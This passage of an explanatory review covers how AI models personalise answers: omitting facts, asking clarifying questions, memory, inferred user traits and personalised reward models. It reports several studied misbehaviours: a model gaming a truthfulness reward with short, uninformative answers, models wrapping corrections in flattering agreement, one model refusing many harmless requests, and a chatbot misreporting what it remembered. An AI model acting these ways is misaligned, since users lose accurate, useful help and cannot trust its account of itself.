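A training experiment in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* provides better evidence. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward called Binary RAR. A response earned 1 point if nothing in it contradicted relevant documents from the web, and 0 otherwise. Since a single mistake lost the whole point, the model did better by leaving out claims likely to be wrong.

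After this training, the average number of claims in the model's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Nearly all of the reduction was in claims that the evidence didn't support, which fell from 21.2 to 5.0.

The original biographies were mostly wrong, so there was a lot to cut. A model that gets nearly every claim right has less to gain. The method can also cut too much. When the researchers let the model drift further from its original behaviour, it earned the reward with short answers that contained few mistakes but little information.

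Binary RAR and the instructions in Phare both made answers shorter, but accuracy rose with Binary RAR and fell with the Phare instructions. This is probably because Binary RAR specifically rewards a model for removing false claims, while an instruction to be brief doesn't specify what to remove, so the model may cut a caveat or correction first.

### A rule for leaving things out

An assistant should include a fact if learning it later would lead the user to act differently or take back a conclusion they had drawn from the short answer. It can leave out the rest. Including every fact that would change the user's beliefs is less workable, because any new fact changes some belief and so almost nothing could be left out.

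If the cook reads only that ink caps are edible, they will conclude that the mushrooms are safe to have with dinner. They would change their mind on learning that ink caps can make people ill when eaten with alcohol, so the assistant should include that warning. It can leave out the Latin name, which wouldn't affect the cook's conclusion. The botany student wants to know about the species, so their answer should include the name.

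Because an assistant often can't tell what a user will do, it has to weigh the chances. It should keep a fact if

chance that it changes what the user does × harm it prevents > cost of reading it

Suppose one cook in five would drink wine with the mushrooms, and the resulting illness is as bad as losing ten hours. A warning about alcohol then prevents an expected loss of two hours and takes about three seconds to read. If an equally bad reaction affected only one cook in 100,000, a warning about it would save about a third of a second on average, less than the time needed to read it, so the assistant should leave it out. The assistant could also drop the alcohol warning for a cook who never drinks, unless guests are coming.

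An assistant that checks facts one at a time can still leave out too much. Suppose a user is considering a flat that is slightly noisy, slightly damp and slightly over budget. No single fault would change the user's mind, so the assistant might omit all three, even though together they would lead the user to reject the flat. The assistant should therefore compare what the user would conclude from the whole short answer and from the whole long one.

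The same test catches claims that a summary has made too broad. A 25-year-old who reads that a drug "helps people sleep" might take it, but would reconsider if they learned that the researchers had tested only older adults. The summary therefore has to include the words "older adults" but can omit the hospital's name. Corrections of false premises nearly always pass the test, because they change something the user already believes.

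### A short answer with more on request

To apply this rule, an assistant needs some knowledge of the user, and if it misjudges the user, it will leave out the wrong things. A layered answer makes such mistakes less harmful by giving a short reply first and more on request. Panigrahi and August tried something similar with 16 people, mostly researchers, who were reading about unfamiliar subjects. A slider beside each answer let the participants move between five levels of complexity.

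Thirteen of the 16 participants valued this flexibility, and when they had no slider, seven described the level they wanted in follow-up messages. A slider also gives readers other versions to compare an answer with, which the people in the construction study lacked. But ten of the 16 wanted the levels to differ more, so the quality of the versions matters as much as having a slider.

Layering can save time even when a system is fairly good at guessing what users want. Suppose a short answer takes 10 seconds to read and a full one takes 90, and 30% of users want the full one. If the second layer continues from the first without repeating it, the average reading time is

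10 + 0.3 × 80 = 34 seconds

A system that always guessed correctly which single text to send would do no better. If it guessed wrong for one user in five, the average would rise to about 45 seconds, because some people who wanted the short answer would get the long one. This comparison leaves out the time it takes to ask for more and assumes people read everything they receive.

The main weakness of layering is that people ask for more only if they suspect they need it. A cook who reads that ink caps are edible has no reason to open a section called "More information", so the warning about alcohol has to be in the first layer. Later layers can hold the reasons, sources and exact figures, but nothing that would reverse the short answer.

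A correction should also come at the start of an answer. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how seven models responded to users who stated something false while asking for search terms, study resources or academic papers. In 29.4% of the responses, the model mixed correction with agreement or praise, and most of the models tended to put the agreement first. A user who read only the opening of such a response would see their error confirmed. An experiment with 300 people suggested that such ambiguous corrections may fail to change what readers believe.

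Vocabulary is harder to layer, because even the first sentence has to use either the technical term or the plain one. The assistant can choose the term to suit the user or, like the laptop adviser, briefly explain the technical term for everyone. The answer should be just as accurate in simpler words, but some models give poorer answers to users who seem less educated.

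## Finding out what a user needs

An assistant can learn about a user in four ways. The user can state a fact, or the assistant can ask for it, infer it from the user's wording, or remember it from an earlier conversation. For the mushroom query, these might look like this:

| Source | Example | Cost | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user states it | "My son just ate this" | The user has to write it | The user leaves out something important |
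| The assistant asks | "Has anyone eaten any of it?" | A delay and an extra reply | The user doesn't reply or doesn't know |
| The assistant infers it | Misspelt words suggest panic | Some loss of privacy | The guess is wrong and nobody notices |
| The assistant remembers it | The user has a three-year-old | The system has to keep private facts | The fact is out of date or concerns someone else |

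### What users leave out

What users say is usually the best evidence of what they need, but they often leave out what they think is obvious. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) studied 653 questions that people had posted with pictures on Korean websites. One person asked, "How do I remove this?", about a metal fitting left in a ceiling. A model rewrote each question to spell out the object and the problem, and people checked the results. GPT-5 scored 48.0% on the original questions and 57.6% on the rewritten ones. GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model, went from 21.2% to 43.0%.

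Web search raised GPT-5's score on the original questions to about 55.6%, still below its score on the clearer, rewritten questions without search. Search can't help much when it's unclear what to look for. But the rewritten questions also described what was in the picture, a task the model was meant to do itself, so missing context may not explain the whole gain from rewriting.

Users also leave things out because they don't yet know what matters. Wen and colleagues collected 203 cases in which junior researchers had reworded a query after a research agent's report disappointed them. In 176 of these, the final query added information missing from the first. Of those first queries, 45% lacked a limit such as a place or period, 37% lacked a technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as which things to compare.

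Their experiment, published in October 2026, removed the same kinds of detail from test queries. Removing limits and technical terms generally lowered scores more than removing preferences. One query was about using an inhaled drug to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the tonsillectomy wasn't mentioned, one agent wrote mostly about bleeding from the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Removing all three kinds of detail cut the three agents' average scores by 60% to 65% on one set of queries and by 26% to 53% on two others.

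The graders marked each report against the original query, so some of this loss was unavoidable. An agent can't know about a tonsillectomy nobody has mentioned, but it can notice that "bleeding" is ambiguous and ask what the user means.

### When to ask

Suppose 70% of the people who send a query need answer A and 30% need answer B. An answer that matches the need is worth 1, and a mismatch is worth 0.2. If the assistant gives everyone A, the average value is

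0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76

If it asks first, everyone gets the right answer, worth 1 minus the cost of the interruption. Asking is therefore better if the interruption costs less than 0.24. If s is the share of users who need A and m is the value of a mismatch, asking pays when

cost of asking < (1 − s) × (1 − m)

| Users who need A (s) | Value of a mismatch (m) | Asking pays if it costs less than |
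|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| 95% | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 70% | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| 95% | −10 | 0.55 |

In the last row, only one user in twenty needs B, but a mismatch does so much harm that the assistant should ask even if the interruption halves the answer's value.

The calculation assumes that everyone replies. If one user in four gives up when asked a question, and so gets no answer, asking first is worth at most 0.75, which is slightly worse than giving everyone A.

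The assistant could instead write one answer that covers both cases. Suppose this answer is worth 0.9 to everyone, because each reader has to work out which part applies to them. That is better than giving everyone A, and asking the user which case applies would be better still only if the interruption reduces the value by less than 0.1. But if each additional case reduces the value by another 0.1, an answer that covers four cases is worth 0.7, and giving everyone A would be better if 70% of users still need it.

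A third possibility is to give A at once and then ask whether B applies. Only the 30% who need B have to reply, so if an interruption reduces the value by c, the average value is 1 − 0.3c. At c = 0.2, this is 0.94, compared with 0.8 for asking first. People who ignore the question still have A. As with a layered answer, this works only if reading the first part alone does no harm.

For the mushroom query, the assistant could combine these methods by saying, "If anyone has eaten some, call the poison centre now. If not, don't eat it unless an expert has examined it. Would you like to know how to identify it?" The parent and the cook get what they need without replying, the student can ask for more, and the quiz player loses a few seconds.

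Research agents seldom ask for clarification. When Wen and colleagues removed all three kinds of detail, GPT-5.4 asked in 13% to 18% of runs, and the other two agents asked in 2% or fewer. When only a limit such as a place or period was missing, each agent asked in at most 2% of runs. Most often, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing.

Sometimes an agent noticed the gap, stated an assumption and carried on. In three of four comparisons, the resulting reports lost more quality than those from agents that hadn't noticed the gap. Agents may notice a gap mainly when the query is especially unclear, so this doesn't show that stating an assumption makes a report worse. A stated assumption also lets the user see what went wrong, a benefit the quality scores didn't measure.

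Training can discourage a model from asking questions if the grader scores only its first reply, much as most tests discourage saying "I don't know". To teach a model when to ask, training has to include a user who replies, score the answer the model then gives, and deduct something from that score for interrupting the user.

Researchers have begun to develop ways for models to find out what users need. Wen and colleagues cite work that uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to choose between asking for clarification and answering when a question about an image lacks context. Other researchers have trained models to communicate more like experts, which might lead the models to ask better questions in fields such as medicine. Others use a measure of the model's uncertainty to decide when it should ask.

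A research agent has the harder task of telling whether another search would fill the gap or only the user can. Wen and colleagues suggest that a possible warning sign is a larger share of search words that come from neither the user nor the documents the agent has found. This share rose when queries lacked detail, probably because the agents were filling the gap from their training. A system could monitor it and prompt the agent to ask the user when it rises.

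### Context as questions and answers

People who test models also need to know what the user wanted, or they can't tell which answer is better. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya and colleagues supply the missing context as follow-up questions and answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", one pair is "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes". Three language models wrote questions with several possible answers each, and the researchers kept only the questions that all three rated as important. People who checked a sample rated about three quarters of the questions as important.

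Each query had about nine follow-up questions on average. Few users would put up with that many, but a judge can read them all together with the answers. The researchers compared models in three ways: without context, with context for the judges only, and with context for both the judges and the models. For GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, human judges reached these verdicts, with ties making up the rest:

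| Who saw the context | Preferred GPT-4o | Preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 49% |
| Judges only | 41% | 51% |
| Judges and models | 53% | 33% |

The human judges' ranking changed only when the models also saw the context, which suggests that GPT-4o won by using it better. Language models acting as judges already preferred GPT-4o, by 54% to 46%, when only the judges saw the context. The human verdicts come from at most 100 queries per row, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But they show how a test without context can favour a model that writes a good general answer over one that adapts better to a particular person.

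When the judges knew what the user needed, they also based their reasons on surface features, such as style and length, 5 to 7 percentage points less often.

Malaviya and colleagues then investigated which users a model's answers suit by default. They had GPT-4o answer queries without context, and had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how relevant each answer would be to different kinds of user. The answers seemed to suit people with a basic understanding of the subject better than experts. They also seemed to suit people from Western cultures, those with middle or high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults better than people of other cultures, incomes and ages.

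Human ratings supported the findings about age and culture better than the finding about income, which is weak. With 25 queries for each, the correlation between human and model ratings was 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income, where 1 is perfect agreement.

This kind of bias matters more than it appears to from the average. If the assistant always gives A, the average value is 0.76, but most people receive an answer worth 1 and the rest receive one worth 0.2. If the same people are in the minority on query after query, they get the worse answer nearly every time.

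In *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues had 400 people in the United States put standard questions to their own ChatGPT accounts in spring 2025. Of the 387 who received a list of cuisines, 378 saw both Italian and Mexican food on it, and only four saw Ethiopian. This does little harm, because someone who prefers Ethiopian food can easily ask for it, but a user who receives medical or financial advice meant for somebody else may not notice.

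### Earlier messages and memories

Much of the context an assistant needs may already be in the conversation. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (Tannenbaum, August 2026) tested what happens without it. GPT-5.4 mini answered the last message of each of 180 conversations three times: given all the earlier messages, given none of them, and given a summary of at most 160 words. GPT-5.5 then judged whether the answers differed enough to change what the user would do, for example by making a different recommendation rather than only using different wording.

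Removing the earlier messages materially changed 44.7% of the answers (95% confidence interval: 34% to 56%). With the summary, 30.8% differed from the answer based on the full conversation. Tannenbaum works for Aiso, a company in the AI-answer business. Half of the conversations came from a commercial collection that outsiders can't inspect, and the rate in that half was 68.5%, compared with 35.4% in the public half.

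Chance probably accounts for some of these differences, because Tannenbaum generated only one answer under each condition and a model can give different answers to the same input. Answers based on a summary satisfied the request about as well as those based on the full conversation (3.78 and 3.80 out of 4). Almost a third of them still differed materially, since two answers can recommend different laptops and both be good. The drop in score to 3.31 without the earlier messages is clearer evidence that those messages matter.

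A system that remembers earlier conversations saves users from repeating themselves, and it can learn their tastes from past choices. But users may not know what a system has stored. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 68% of the ChatGPT users didn't know that it kept a list of memories, including 55% of those whose lists weren't empty. Some lists contained details of the user's health or drug use, or facts about their friends and children. One user reported that nothing on their list was true.

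Asking ChatGPT what information it had about a user was not a reliable check. Among users who had put their name in ChatGPT's instructions, 39% were told that it didn't have their name. Among those who hadn't, 24% were told that it had their name, and in 15 of those 36 cases it gave the wrong name. ChatGPT's memory has changed since 2025, so these rates may be different now.

Even an accurate memory can go out of date. If 3% of users change their medication every month, a memory of someone's medication has a 69% chance of still being right after a year (0.97¹²) and a 48% chance after two. A system that stores the date with each fact can estimate this and ask "Are you still taking it?" when a mistake would matter. It needs no estimate for a note that a user is pregnant, which will be wrong a year later unless the user has become pregnant again.

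A memory can also be right but concern the wrong person. When a parent asks about a mushroom their small child has eaten, the stored profile may describe a healthy adult. An assistant that used the parent's weight and medical history without saying so would give advice suited to the parent rather than the child. If it states the fact it is relying on, as in "for an adult of your weight", the parent can correct it. People also ask on behalf of patients, elderly relatives and friends, often without mentioning it.

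### What models infer unasked

A user's wording also contains clues, but they are often weak. Suppose 20% of users are in a real hurry, and 60% of these write very short messages, compared with 30% of everyone else. By Bayes' rule, the chance that someone who writes a short message is in a hurry is

(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 1/3

The clue raises the chance from 20% to 33%, but an assistant that treated every short message as urgent would still be wrong two times out of three. Inference can still help an assistant decide whether to ask. If a clue raises the chance that a user needs A from 70% to 90%, asking is worthwhile only if its downside is less than 0.08, whereas the limit without the clue was 0.24.

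Models may infer much more about a user than that they are in a hurry. As a language model processes a text, it represents each word as a long list of numbers. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for information about the user in the numbers inside Llama 2 Chat, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta. They had language models write thousands of conversations with imaginary users of known age, gender, education and social class.

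The researchers then trained small programs called probes on the model's numbers. A probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability, such as a 90% chance that the user is a woman. The best probe for each attribute was right 94% to 98% of the time on invented conversations that weren't used to train it.

The prototype TalkTuner displays a chatbot's estimates about its user beside the chat and lets the user change them. When 19 people tried it, the estimates of their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six exchanges. But all 19 had degrees, and 17 were under 35. Always guessing "adult woman with a college education" would have been right more than 80% of the time. Over the whole conversation, the estimates were less accurate for women (59%) than for men (70%).

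Changing this information gives better evidence that the model uses it. Chen and colleagues altered the model's internal numbers to make the user seem, for example, richer or poorer, without changing the conversation. GPT-4 then compared pairs of responses and correctly matched them to the two kinds of user for at least 28 of the 30 questions on each attribute.

Some of the changes were harmful. When the researchers asked about travelling to Hawaii, the model suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they changed the user's social class to low, it said there were no direct flights. In another conversation, the same change shortened a planned ten-day holiday in the Maldives to eight days. A user without the display could not have known that the model had made an assumption about their income, let alone corrected it.

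Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the researchers changed its numbers deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often chatbots do this on their own. Wang and colleagues provide evidence from the real accounts of 400 Gemini users as well as the 400 ChatGPT users. For each chatbot, they recruited equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Most differences between the answers these four groups received were too small to distinguish from chance. But both chatbots recommended different haircuts to men and women, and Gemini also recommended different credit cards and neighbourhoods.

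Tests that state the user's race or gender in the prompt give very different results from tests with real accounts. When Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to keep in mind that the user was Black, it recommended the film *Black Panther* every time, compared with 6% of the time for White users. Only one of the 400 people with real ChatGPT accounts, half of whom were Black, received that recommendation. A model may therefore react strongly to a fact that the user states but hardly at all to the weaker clues in an ordinary account.

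When the chatbots did seem to infer something personal, they could be badly wrong. ChatGPT recommended Grindr, a dating app used mainly by queer men, to 60 people, only two of whom identified as queer men. The chatbots did better with location. An earlier version of the study, *Personalization in Practice*, reports that users recognised 81% of Gemini's restaurant recommendations and 59% of ChatGPT's as local, excluding answers that listed only chains. But a chatbot can get a user's location without guessing it from their wording. Google states that it always collects location data for Gemini.

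People disagree about how much personalisation they want. In a separate survey of 1,200 people, 66% of those asked wanted a personalised answer to "What should I make for dinner tonight?", but only 21% wanted one to a question about programming. Black participants worried more than White participants, and women more than men, about both overly generic answers and answers based on stereotypes. Switching off all inference about users would reduce the risk of stereotyping but increase the risk of generic answers.

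Many users find it hard to write their own rules for personalisation. When Wang and colleagues asked for instructions on what to personalise, one person wrote, "Dear Chatbot kindly help me personalize my choices". A specific question at the right moment would probably reveal more. For example, an assistant can ask about a user's hair before recommending a haircut.

### When ordinary advice is unsafe

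Missing context does the most harm to people for whom ordinary advice is dangerous. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) use "user welfare safety" to mean how safe advice is for a particular person who acts on it. They collected answers to health and money questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's o3 then rated each answer's safety from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a person with a particular profile. People with professional experience in health or finance had written the profiles, each with 14 facts such as income, debts and illnesses.

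Without a profile, the answers scored about 5 ("safe"). For people with few vulnerabilities, they scored 5 or 6. For people with several serious ones, such as a low income, a chronic illness and little support, the same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). The researchers didn't check these scores against ratings by experts, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but scores dropped for all three models and both subjects.

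Users can get better answers by saying more about themselves, but this may not be enough. Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the user's profile to each query and collected new answers. With more facts, the score for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, but it was still about a point lower than a judge would have given without seeing the profile. Either the missing facts mattered too, or the models made poor use of those they had.

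It made no significant difference whether the researchers chose the facts that professionals considered most relevant or those that users said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists were nearly the same. For health questions, an average of 4.5 of the top five facts appeared on both. Users may therefore have a better idea of what matters than their short queries suggest. But these users were choosing from a list of 14 facts, and people typing into an empty chat box have no list to remind them what to mention. An assistant could remind them by asking questions.

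*Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to choose which questions to ask a user. Its benchmark, PENGUIN, contains 14,000 scenarios about subjects such as health, money and relationships. In one, a person asks whether to leave a partner of five years whom they still love. Each scenario comes with up to ten facts about the user, including age, job, health and emotional state. When six models received these facts, their average safety score rose from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5. Part of the score measures how well the response fits the user's circumstances, so some improvement was almost inevitable.

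Some facts helped much more than others. The researchers' system, RAISE, tries many sequences of questions on sample queries in advance and stores those that improve safety most. When a new query arrives, it looks up a suitable sequence, asks the user for one fact at a time, and answers once it estimates that it has enough information. It asked an average of 2.7 questions and raised safety scores by 31.6%, which is most of the 43.2% gain seen when the models had all the facts. However, some of the facts concern mental health and self-harm, which a person might not want to discuss with a chatbot.

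A model may have the right facts about a user and still not use them. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim et al., 2025) gave 18 models a user's profile together with a request that would be harmless for most people but dangerous for that user. For example, a pregnant woman might ask a shopping assistant to buy beer, or someone with an eating disorder might ask how long a person can go without food. On average, the models refused only 18.6% of these requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the most, at 63.8%, but it also refused about 30% of requests when the profile described someone for whom they were harmless. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

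In and colleagues counted only a refusal as safe, which is too simple. The assistant could tell the woman about the risk of drinking during pregnancy and offer alcohol-free beer. It could also ask who the beer is for, since she may be buying it for guests.

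## Fitting the answer to the user

Suppose an assistant has learned that the botany student likes long answers with Latin names and sources, and that the cook wants two plain sentences. It can act on this in three ways:

| Method | What goes in | What the system computes | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | The query and written instructions about the user | One response from an unchanged model | A response written to the instructions |
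| Routing | The query, the user's tastes, and several models or finished responses | A score for each option | The option with the highest score |
| Training | Many people's choices between responses, including some of this user's | A scoring rule or a model that varies with the user | Responses that suit this user's past choices |

This kind of training is meant to capture preferences that users may never have stated, whereas training for confidence targets taught one model to follow a number given in the prompt.

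### Estimating what users like

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) compares steering and routing on the same scale. It uses 128,317 votes on 105 models from the website Arena, cast in mid-2024 and mid-2025. Arena users send a query, read anonymous responses from two randomly chosen models, and then pick one, declare a tie or reject both.

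The researchers recorded 13 features of each response, such as its length, tables, emoji, links and hedging, and had another language model grade its factual accuracy from 0 to 10. They then estimated how much each of these must have mattered to produce the votes. In simplified form, the value of a response to a user is

V = (tastes × features) + appeal of the model − (accuracy weight × cost of errors)

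and the chance that the user prefers response A to response B, if they don't reject both, is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

Two responses of equal value each win half the time, and when their values differ by 1, the better one wins 73% of the time. The tastes and the accuracy weight vary with both the user and the prompt.

Accuracy mattered most. A typical user would pick a response graded 7 for accuracy over an otherwise identical one graded 3 about 73% of the time. Users' tastes in style varied widely. For example, the average user slightly preferred responses with tables, but 42% preferred responses without them.

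Fradkin and colleagues treated every vote as if it came from a different person, so they could estimate how tastes vary across the population but not what any one person likes. To test steering and routing, they drew imaginary users from this distribution and used the formula to predict which responses those users would prefer, with no real votes on the new responses. The predictions assume that a user's tastes stay the same from one query to the next, although some of the variation in the votes may come from the same person wanting different things on different days.

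### Steering with instructions

To test steering, Fradkin and colleagues turned the strongest preferences of 100 imaginary users into lists of up to four instructions. The instructions in one list were to give a short answer with measured claims and no links or emoji. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest average value of the ten models they compared, then answered 100 prompts for each user.

The steered responses had a predicted win rate of 68% against the model's ordinary ones. When the researchers scored the same responses by the average user's tastes, the win rate was 49%, so the instructions made the responses better for the intended user but not for people in general.

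Links accounted for 42% of the gain, and the formula credits a link whether or not it works. A model told to include links may invent some. If links had no value, the win rate would fall to 61%.

A test of a different kind of steering with real people had less encouraging results. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot responses in 2023. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. One model's prompt listed the person's age, gender, job and similar facts, sometimes with a summary of their earlier preferences. Another model had no information about the person, and the other two were specially trained. People chose the opening response from the model with the personal description 17.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the model with no information.

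The described users may have been reacting to length. The model with the description wrote openings that averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the model without it, and its disadvantage in the rankings was no longer significant after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length. The models were also from the Llama 3 family and had 8 or 70 billion parameters, and larger models may use such descriptions better.

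Another likely reason is that a description of the user doesn't tell the model what to do. "Keep the answer short" is an instruction, but "the user is a 34-year-old engineer" could lead a model to shorten its answer, add equations or mention engineering for no reason. An assistant that has learned how a user likes questions answered should therefore probably put that preference in its prompt as an instruction. Facts such as an allergy still have to go in as facts, because they change what is true or safe for the user.

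### Routing between responses

Fradkin and colleagues collected responses from ten models to 4,916 prompts and compared several routers, which choose among those responses, with a system that always used Gemini 2.5 Pro. A router that had only the prompt and the responses picked the response the average user would like best, and its predicted win rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro was 54%. When the router also had information about the user's tastes, the predicted win rate was 65%.

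Both figures include cases where the router picked the Gemini response anyway, which count as half a win. The router with the user's tastes did so 29% of the time, and won 71% of the remaining cases:

0.29 × 0.5 + 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.65

Some of this gain comes from having ten attempts at the answer. When the same router chose among ten Gemini responses, it still won 61% of the time. Using ten different models helped only when the router had information about the user's tastes. Without that information, ten Gemini responses did slightly better than one from each of ten models.

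A real system would have to learn these tastes. In a simulation, the researchers showed each imaginary user two responses per round, one from the model that looked best for that user so far and one from another model picked at random. After each choice, the system updated its estimate of the user's tastes by Bayes' rule. Ten choices closed 29% of the gap between routing without the user's tastes and routing with them, and 40 choices closed 58%, for a win rate of 60%.

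Generating ten responses to use one is expensive, and a user who is in a hurry has to wait for the slowest of them. The obvious alternative is to choose a model before it answers, but this gave up most of the gain:

| What the system does | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| Chooses among ten responses, using the prompt | 54% |
| Chooses among ten responses, using the prompt and the user's tastes | 65% |
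| Chooses a model in advance, using the prompt | 50% |
| Chooses a model in advance, using 40 past choices | 53% |
| Chooses a model in advance, using both | 54% |
| Steers Gemini 2.5 Pro* | 68% |
| Chooses a model in advance and steers it* | 72% |
| Chooses among steered and ordinary responses from six models* | 77% |

\* On a subset of 100 prompts, with the user's tastes known.

Choosing in advance does badly partly because a model writes a different response each time. The researchers had nine models answer 497 prompts five times each. For the average user, a model's special advantage on a particular prompt had a standard deviation of 0.54, while the value of its responses to that same prompt varied from one attempt to the next with a standard deviation of 0.56. The share of this variation that would persist if the model answered again is

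0.54² ÷ (0.54² + 0.56²) ≈ 0.48

So even a perfect forecast of how well each model usually handles a prompt would miss about half of what makes one response better than another. A router that waits until the models have responded can check which one happened to write a good response.

Forecasting from the prompt alone, the router achieved only 5% of the gain it could have had by reading the responses. It achieved 47% when Fradkin and colleagues gave it each model's average over four responses to the same prompt, so better forecasting could recover much more of the gain. Information about the user loses less of its value when the router has to choose before seeing the responses, because a user's taste for long answers, for example, applies to every prompt, and the random variation averages out across prompts.

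For an assistant with time to write only one response, the best option in the table is to choose a model that suits the user and steer it. These win rates describe systems from 2025 or earlier, and Fradkin and colleagues put more weight on the method than on the exact gains. Newer models may follow instructions better, which would favour steering, and may differ less from one another, which would make routing less useful.

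### Training on individual choices

Developers commonly use a reward model for reinforcement learning. This is a program trained on people's choices between pairs of responses to score new ones. An ordinary reward model gives a response the same score regardless of who reads it. If half of its users prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, it learns to ignore length, even though every user has a preference.

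Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, add a user variable, z, so that the score becomes

r(response, z)

An encoder turns a few of the user's past choices into a list of numbers, z. Another part of the system uses z to score each response. Training adjusts both parts together until they predict people's choices well, without anyone deciding in advance what the numbers mean. So a user who keeps picking the shorter response should end up with a z that gives short responses higher scores.

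The researchers tested this on two kinds of simulated user. One always chose the more helpful response in a pair and the other always chose the more honest one, and the test used pairs on which they disagreed. A small ordinary reward model predicted 50% of the choices correctly, no better than chance, and the version with z predicted 75%. With four kinds of user, the figures were 53% and 61%.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that this method can fail when it has little data about each user. The scoring part may learn not to use z, so everyone gets the same scores again. Their remedy adds fictitious users with mirror-image preferences, which pushes the encoder to tell users apart.

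A simpler design builds each user's score from shared parts. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write the score that user i gives to response y to query x as a weighted sum:

r_i(x, y) = λ_i1 φ_1(x, y) + λ_i2 φ_2(x, y) + … + λ_iJ φ_J(x, y)

Each φ (phi) is a score that is the same for all users, and each λ (here a user's weight, not the error penalty) is how much user i cares about it. Suppose there are only two parts, brevity and detail. The cook gives them weights of 3 and 1, and the student 1 and 3:

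| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Detail | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Cook's score | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Student's score | 1.5 | 2.7 |

The choice formula from the Arena study gives a 77% chance that the cook prefers A and a 23% chance that the student does. In practice, a neural network learns the parts from many people's choices but doesn't name them. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to label them afterwards, it suggested contrasts such as informal and formal, or concise and elaborate.

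The advantage is that the system needs to learn only the weights for a new user, and in one test, using more than six parts brought little improvement. The system also picks the pairs of responses for which the user's choice is hardest to predict, which made 15 choices as informative as more than 40 between random pairs. It can then use the finished score to choose or guide responses without retraining the language model.

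Shenfeld and colleagues tried this with 28 volunteers. Each volunteer made 15 choices for the system to learn from, then chose 15 times between an ordinary GPT-4o response and one adapted to them. They preferred the adapted response 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%). In tests with simulated users, the method did about as well as Poddar's after five choices and better after 20, with win rates of 85% and 80% against ordinary responses.

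*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises such methods for estimating each user's weights separately and treating the estimates as exact. This matters most for new users. After three choices, a system may guess that a user dislikes detail, but the evidence is too weak to justify leaving much out.

The language model can also take account of the person directly. In *Personalized LLM for Generating Customized Responses to the Same Query*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2024) give the model two encoders, one shared by all questioners and one specific to each. Training makes the model's representations of conversations with the same person more similar and those of conversations with different people less similar, so the same query can produce a different response for each questioner. But the same person can ask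 as the cook one evening and as the parent the next, so the model still has to use what the conversation reveals about the situation.

The study by Kirk and colleagues offers the best test of whether individual training is worth the effort, because it compares two trained models. One learned from the pooled ratings of the original 1,500 participants. The other also learned a separate representation of each person from their own ratings, which averaged about 45 per person. When people chose among the four opening responses, 31.8% picked the individual model and 28.5% the pooled one, a difference of borderline statistical significance. After longer conversations, they rated the individual model 1.5 points higher out of 100.

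Most of the benefit therefore came from training on a varied group of people. Fradkin and colleagues, by contrast, estimated that knowing the user accounts for 69% of the gain from routing, but their imaginary users had fixed tastes that the router knew exactly. Kirk and colleagues had to infer real people's tastes from ratings two years old. Changing tastes may not explain much of the difference, since 92% of participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences. It may instead be hard to learn a person's tastes from a few dozen ratings of responses to unrelated queries.

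Participants found methods that use ratings or stated preferences more acceptable than methods that infer preferences from things like demographics, chat history or psychological traits. The average acceptability scores were 74 and 53, on a scale from 0 to 100.

### Five days with a personalised assistant

A user's reaction to one response may not last. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) followed 992 people who discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions. The control chatbot kept nothing from one day to the next. The memory version received a summary of the person's earlier sessions, and the survey version received a profile based on a long questionnaire that everyone had filled in beforehand.

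People rated both personalised chatbots as much more personalised than the control, but personalisation changed little else. Over the five days, people in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and to find it more competent and useful, at about the same rate. Without a control group, these effects of repeated use could easily have been mistaken for effects of personalisation.

After the first session, both personalised groups reported being less willing to take advice than the control group, by about 0.4 of a standard deviation. The gap narrowed over the following days, especially in the survey group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it presumptuous when a chatbot seems to know them before they have got to know it. That can't fully explain the result, because the memory chatbot had nothing to remember in the first session. But it did have the same instructions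 on how to personalise, which may have put people off.

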